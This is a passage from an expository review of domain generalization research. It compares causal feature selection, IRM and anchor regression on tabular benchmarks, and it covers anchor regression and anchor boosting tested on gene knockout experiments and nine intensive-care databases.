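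In all 16 tasks, models with access to every feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the original domains and the new one. Models using the larger set of causal features came second, and those using the strict set came last. The models with all features generally lost no more accuracy in the new domain than the causal models did. In the five tasks with features that were probably effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

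This is partly because the restricted models lose information. For two intensive-care tasks, the strictly causal set contained 5 of 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models restricted to strictly causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. But the larger set had 1,445 features in those intensive-care tasks, and it didn't beat the full set either.

Nastl and Hardt also ran IRM and four other causally motivated learning methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of them improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. ICP selected any variables as causes in only one of the six tasks on which they report results. This fits its reputation for caution, but ICP gave no usable predictor in the other five. Nastl and Hardt did not run anchor regression.

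The result counts less against anchor regression than against causal feature selection. Anchor regression keeps all the inputs and changes their weights, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues had already argued that purely causal predictors are too cautious when shifts are small. Nastl and Hardt ran similar simulations and likewise found that causal features do better only under strong shifts. But if the shifts in these 16 tasks are mild, a γ close to 1 may be about right, and anchor regression would then improve little on least squares.

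### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between domains. Many of the supposedly causal features, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed the most. For many of the other features that relation hardly changed, so a model that used them had extra information that remained reliable.

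Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. In either case, the theory does not guarantee that the chosen features will be stable. Nastl and Hardt would probably accept much of this, since they say their results do not contradict the theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. This is still a problem for someone who has to build a predictor, because expert knowledge about causes was not enough to find stable features, and ICP, which does test for stability, usually returned no features.

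The reply also includes a simulation in which the causal predictor wins. The outcome is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, the model with all features does better. If s changes to −1, the causal model does better. In fact, a full reversal isn't necessary. If x and r are independent and have mean zero, the excess squared error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the full model and s² for the causal one. The causal model therefore wins as soon as s falls below ½. (This threshold is calculated from their equation.) The simulation illustrates the condition clearly, but it doesn't tell us how often real data meet it.

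*When Shift Happens* also attributes the weak results of invariance methods to hidden confounders, and adds that features with information about those confounders help. On eight tabular datasets, a standard neural network averaged 73.3% in new domains and IRM 64.9%. Boosted decision trees averaged 77.0% with all features and 69.9% with only the causal ones. These averages cover five random, untuned settings per method, so they probably exaggerate IRM's weakness.

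### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

A more general objection is that most benchmarks don't test what invariance methods are designed to do. Models with higher accuracy in the training domains usually also have higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern should disappear if relying on unstable correlations hurts performance in a benchmark's new domains, because the models that rely on them most would do best in the training domains and worst in the new ones. They still found the pattern in most of the leading benchmarks they audited.

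*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen and co-authors, states that a suitable test requires the non-causal correlations to reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. Colored MNIST meets this condition.

Average scores may also hide real failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with better training-domain accuracy tend to do worse. They report finding such groups in widely used benchmarks, some containing over half of the test set. Because the search was designed to find these groups, their size is weak evidence of how often a user will meet a whole new domain with the same pattern.

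This objection weakens the case against invariance methods, but it isn't evidence for them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), an earlier medical benchmark, created the missing shifts artificially. Domain generalization methods clearly beat ERM only when the false correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than an ERM model trained without that correlation. On Colored MNIST, as we saw, IRM needed data from the test domain to beat ERM.

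The robustness theorem for anchor regression covers only additive shifts, so a benchmark that reverses a correlation is not quite the right test for the method. In Colored MNIST, for example, the rule that determines a digit's color differs between domains. A fair benchmark would use additive shifts in directions in which the training data also shifted, and would report the worst error as well as the average.

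### ERM in 2025 and 2026

Plain ERM is no longer the best method on DomainBed, but the most consistent gains have come from combining models. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that invariance methods still do not consistently outperform ERM, whereas ensembles outperform it by a large margin. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, and a variant that needs less computation averages the weights of one network at different points in training. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) also treats ensembles and weight averaging as stronger than ERM, though its versions combine 18 models. ERM has also improved. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes how better starting weights and training procedures can substantially strengthen it.

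IRM still trails ERM in the PACS results in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), where ERM averages 83.8% and IRM 81.1%. IRM is also behind in the worst case, with 71.1% in its weakest domain against 76.0% for ERM. Fishr, a newer invariance method that makes the variance of the training gradients similar across domains, beats ERM on both measures, with an average of 85.5% and a minimum of 78.4%.

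In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a DomainBed-style comparison on data that combine video, sound, text or other signals. They trained 7,402 networks across 95 tasks but did not test IRM or anchor regression. They describe the gains of specialized methods over ERM as marginal. That is true for sentiment analysis, where the best method reached 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but less so elsewhere. In diagnosing motor faults, the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%, and in one video dataset the lead was about five points. The method that did best on that video dataset with picture and sound came last on motor faults, so a user could not have relied on the winner from one task in the next.

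Results also depend on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a causal method that came first on three DomainBed datasets when all methods used the same fixed image features, with average gains of roughly two to four points. When the methods could retrain the whole network, on PACS with photographs as the held-out domain, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest of the four PACS domains, so this check leaves little room for differences. The fixed-feature test is closer to Bühlmann's setting, in which the inputs are measurements that the method cannot relearn.

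## Tests of anchor regression on gene and hospital data

Researchers have tried anchor regression on data from gene experiments and on hospital records. Gene experiments suit a test of the method because the researchers know which variable they disturbed in each environment. Hospital records are closer to how people would use the method, but nobody knows exactly what differs between two hospitals.

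### Gene knockouts

Kostin and colleagues tested their theorem about unseen directions on measurements from single human cells. Biologists had used CRISPR to suppress one gene in some of the cells. Kostin and colleagues took 28 genes that are always active in undisturbed cells and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data for each problem contained 10,691 undisturbed cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed. In the test sets, new cells had either that same gene or a different input gene suppressed, and the second group made up 0, 33, 67 or 100% of the cells.

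Anchor regression and DRIG predicted best when the test data contained no unfamiliar knockouts. When it contained any, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the researchers' own estimator, which adds a penalty for unseen directions to the objective, outperformed the existing methods. Its lead over anchor regression and DRIG grew with the share of unfamiliar knockouts. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of older invariance methods, including ICP, rose considerably.

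Anchor regression likely did worse than least squares partly because the input genes are correlated. When the method reduces the weight on the gene that shifted in training, it can move some of that weight to the other two, which shift in the new test data.

The ranking depends on settings that the researchers fixed by hand. They used γ = 50 for both anchor regression and DRIG. If anchor regression weights environments by their number of cells, as its standard version does, this setting covers shifts only about 0.3 times as large as the knockout itself, because the 20 disturbed cells are just 0.2% of the training data. A reader might instead infer from γ = 50 that it covers shifts seven times as large as those in training. (The 0.3 figure is calculated from the definition of the set in Theorem 1.) A different γ might have changed the size of the gaps. The assumption of additive shifts also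 holds roughly at best, because suppressing a gene lies between adding an amount to a variable and fixing its value.

Shen and colleagues got a more favorable result with a different type of cell from the same collection of experiments. They predicted one gene from nine others. Their training data contained 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten further environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with a different one of the ten genes suppressed. In each of several hundred test environments, a gene outside the model was suppressed. They kept the 50 test environments on which least squares, fitted to the undisturbed cells, did worst. The largest error across these 50 fell for both anchor regression and DRIG as γ increased to about 5, then hardly changed. DRIG's largest error was generally lower.

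The test knockouts were new here too, but the training data included a knockout of every gene in the model. Eleven environments can shift the means in ten directions, as many as the model has genes, so probably few directions were unseen. In Kostin and colleagues' experiment, the training data covered one of three inputs. The two results are therefore compatible, and both fit the theory.

Keeping only the 50 environments where least squares did worst favors the alternatives to it. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues show individual environments with other patterns. As γ increased, the error fell and then rose in some environments, and rose throughout in others, which probably differed little from the undisturbed cells.

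They also ran a test on intensive-care records, with four regions of the United States as the training environments, 784 observations for training and 67 for testing. Anchor regression did no better than pooled least squares. That isn't surprising, since the means of four regions differ in at most three directions and the model had 31 inputs. A test on 67 observations could also easily miss a small gain.

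### Nine intensive-care databases

Malte Londschien, Manuel Burger, Gunnar Rätsch and Bühlmann ran a far larger test in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025, revised February 2026). The mixed or negative results they cite as motivation include DomainBed and earlier intensive-care research in which other domain generalization methods barely improved on simple baselines.

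Their data cover about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine databases on three continents. Burger and other co-authors had begun converting such records to a common format in *Towards Foundation Models* (Burger, Sergeev and colleagues, 2024). There are four prediction tasks:

- the level of lactate in the blood four hours ahead (high lactate is one sign of circulatory failure)
- the level of creatinine 24 hours ahead (high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure)
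- whether circulatory failure will begin within eight hours
- whether acute kidney injury will begin within 48 hours

Each model has 100 to 200 inputs, which summarize the patient's recent measurements and treatments.

The researchers set apart three databases as the most dissimilar. PICdb covers a children's hospital in China, Zigong contains only patients with a suspected infection, and NWICU, from the Chicago area, has sparser records than the rest. To test on these three, they trained models on the other six. To test on one of the six, they trained on the remaining five. The anchor was normally the database label, so the linear theorem covers at most five directions of shift, while the models have 100 or more inputs.

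### Anchor boosting

The study also responds to the criticism that anchor regression is linear. Many clinical models use boosted trees, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees. Londschien and colleagues combine this technique with the anchor penalty, an idea that Bühlmann had proposed in 2020. For a numerical outcome, their method works as follows:

1. Predict the average outcome for every patient.
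2. Compute each patient's error, and add γ − 1 times the part of the error that the anchors predict. With database labels as anchors, that part is the mean error in the patient's database.
3. Fit a small decision tree to these adjusted errors. The tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, by asking up to three questions about the inputs.
4. Choose the value that each leaf adds to the prediction so that the anchor regression objective becomes as small as possible.
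5. Add a tenth of the tree's output to the predictions, and return to step 2. The study used 1,000 trees.

Suppose a patient's outcome is 0.5 above its prediction, and outcomes in the same database average 0.2 above theirs. With γ = 4, the next tree's target for this patient is 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1, so errors shared across a database get the most weight.

Step 4 must set all the leaves together, because patients from one database fall in different leaves and the penalty depends on their joint mean. An earlier version that set each leaf separately failed at γ of 50 or more, even when it added only a thousandth of each tree. The new version takes up to a minute for a million observations with 100 inputs on a 32-core machine. For yes-or-no outcomes, the method applies a similar penalty to a substitute for the error.

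The researchers acknowledge that anchor boosting has no counterpart to Theorem 1, and mention only a very preliminary result for infinite γ. They rely on the intuition that making mean errors more similar across environments should also help in the nonlinear case. Trees predict a constant value beyond the range of the training data, so their predictions cannot become extreme as those of a linear model can. This is a cautious way to extrapolate, but it doesn't answer the objection of Christiansen and colleagues that the data give no information about the true function outside that range.

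### How much the penalty helped

The table shows the reduction in mean squared error for creatinine when γ is above 1, compared with the same method without the penalty. A dash means the researchers describe no clear gain.

| Database | Country | Patients | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | Netherlands | 19,993 | – | – |
| eICU | United States | 188,257 | about 1% | small |
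| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | about 1% | – |
| MIMIC-III (older records) | United States | 27,337 | about 1% | small |
| MIMIC-IV | United States | 65,204 | – | – |
| SICdb | Austria | 21,403 | – | 1–3% |
| NWICU (set apart) | United States | 22,969 | about 1% | – |
| PICdb (set apart) | China | 12,565 | about 3% | 1–3% |
| Zigong (set apart) | China | 2,583 | – | 1–3% |

For acute kidney injury, adding the penalty to boosted trees improved a standard score for predicting rare events by about 4% on PICdb and about 1% on some other databases. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty helped on some databases, often those that differed from the rest.

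These percentages are hard to judge because errors vary much more between databases than with γ. (This variation also violates the linear theory's assumption that outcomes are equally noisy everywhere.) The researchers therefore convert errors into numbers of patients. They train models on larger and larger samples from the new database until one predicts as well as the outside model. The size of that sample, say 2,000 patients, measures how useful the outside model is.

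In the best cases, the penalty roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the outside model. For creatinine, these cases were MIMIC-III with boosted trees, and eICU, SICdb and Zigong with linear models. On PICdb, fewer than 100 local patients were enough, and the penalty changed that number relatively little.

Londschien and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps most in the most dissimilar databases. PICdb supports this if we measure the benefit in percentages but not if we measure it in patients. Measured in patients, three of the four largest benefits are in databases that were not singled out as dissimilar. A safer conclusion is that the penalty often helps a little and sometimes considerably, but we can't reliably predict where.

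Bühlmann's group designed the method, chose the tasks and ran the test. The test mostly compares anchor methods with and without the penalty, and it includes neither IRM nor DRIG, so it can show that the penalty improves on ordinary training but not that it is better than other ways to achieve robustness. Other researchers could check the results, since the code is public and eight of the nine databases are available through the research platform PhysioNet.

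### Trouble with γ and the anchors

The gains above require a well-chosen γ. To choose γ without data from the new hospital, the researchers left out one training database at a time and took the value with the lowest average error. This usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the six main databases but too small for the three set apart. A user who followed this rule would probably have missed part of the gain on PICdb, where the possible percentage gain was largest.

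Both of Bühlmann's suggestions for choosing γ had problems in this study. When γ is chosen by the worst case across the left-out databases, a database that is harder to predict than the others determines that worst case, however little it has shifted. Setting γ from the expected size of future shifts is also a problem, because the best γ depends on more than the size of the shift. The study's linear models also have an ordinary penalty on large coefficients, and when the researchers made that penalty ten times stronger, the best γ became about ten times smaller. They know of no earlier work that explains this pattern, and they saw no clear equivalent in boosted trees.

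The choice of anchor mattered less than the theory would suggest. The researchers compared four:

- the database label
- the label combined with the type of admission, insurance, hospital ward and year, where available
- the patient's diagnosis codes
- the patient's identity

Hospitals typically assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the course of the illness influences them. This breaks the assumption that anchors come from outside the system. Even so, for linear models predicting lactate, a γ above 1 could reduce the error on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb with each of the four anchors. The researchers take this as a sign that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions.

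A less favorable explanation is that the anchor penalty may work partly like ordinary regularization, which would also fit the trade-off between the two penalties. In the theorem, the anchors determine which shifts the method guards against, so it is odd that all four anchors helped with the same three databases, unless they happen to move the data in similar directions. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and under either one, the good results with diagnosis codes don't extend the theorem's guarantee to those codes.

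### When to use local data

Londschien and colleagues call performance without any data from the new hospital "rather poor", so they also tested models that use some of its records. A linear model can start from the coefficients estimated at other hospitals and change them only as far as the local data support. With boosted trees, refitting keeps each tree's splits but changes the values in its leaves to a mixture of the old value and one estimated from local patients. A leaf with no local patients keeps its old value.

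The best approach depends on the number of local patients, and the study distinguishes three regimes:

- With very few local patients, the hospital should use the outside model unchanged, since refitting would mostly add noise.
- With more, it should refit the outside model.
- With many, it should train a new model on local data alone, because the outside data no longer help.

For five of the six main databases, the outside data were worth roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once there were around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. SICdb was less similar to the rest, to about the same degree as NWICU. For lactate and creatinine on PICdb, the outside data were worth only about 100 patients. The highest thresholds are uncertain because only two databases have more than 50,000 patients and the researchers extended the curves beyond their data.

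Collecting a few hundred local records would therefore help a children's hospital like the one in PICdb more than any choice of γ. The hospital could also choose γ more easily by testing different values on those records.

### Scaling as an alternative

Another way to get a model that works in new hospitals is to train a larger model on more data. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model, ICareFM, intended for many tasks and hospitals. Londschien and Bühlmann are co-authors, so they are pursuing both approaches.

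Londschien and colleagues report that that work found a "square-root" law, in which quadrupling the outside data improves predictions about as much as doubling the local data. Without local training data, ICareFM performed as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients. Anchor boosting achieved a similar result on most of the main databases.

In its best cases, the anchor penalty had the same effect as doubling the number of local patients. The law implies that achieving this effect with outside data would take roughly four times as much of it. This estimate is generous, because it uses the most favorable databases and applies a law from one kind of model to another. Still, the penalty is very easy to add, while few researchers could find four times as many intensive-care records.

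*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports a similar benefit from pooled data. Its model was trained on several collections of patient records, then trained further on a different dataset to predict deaths. It did better than models trained only for that task, particularly with fewer than 5,000 examples. This resembles the middle regime above, in which refitting an outside model works best.

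However, more data might not help with a children's hospital if nearly all the additional patients were adults, and the anchor penalty has a similar limit. The intensive-care study did not add the penalty to a foundation model, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.
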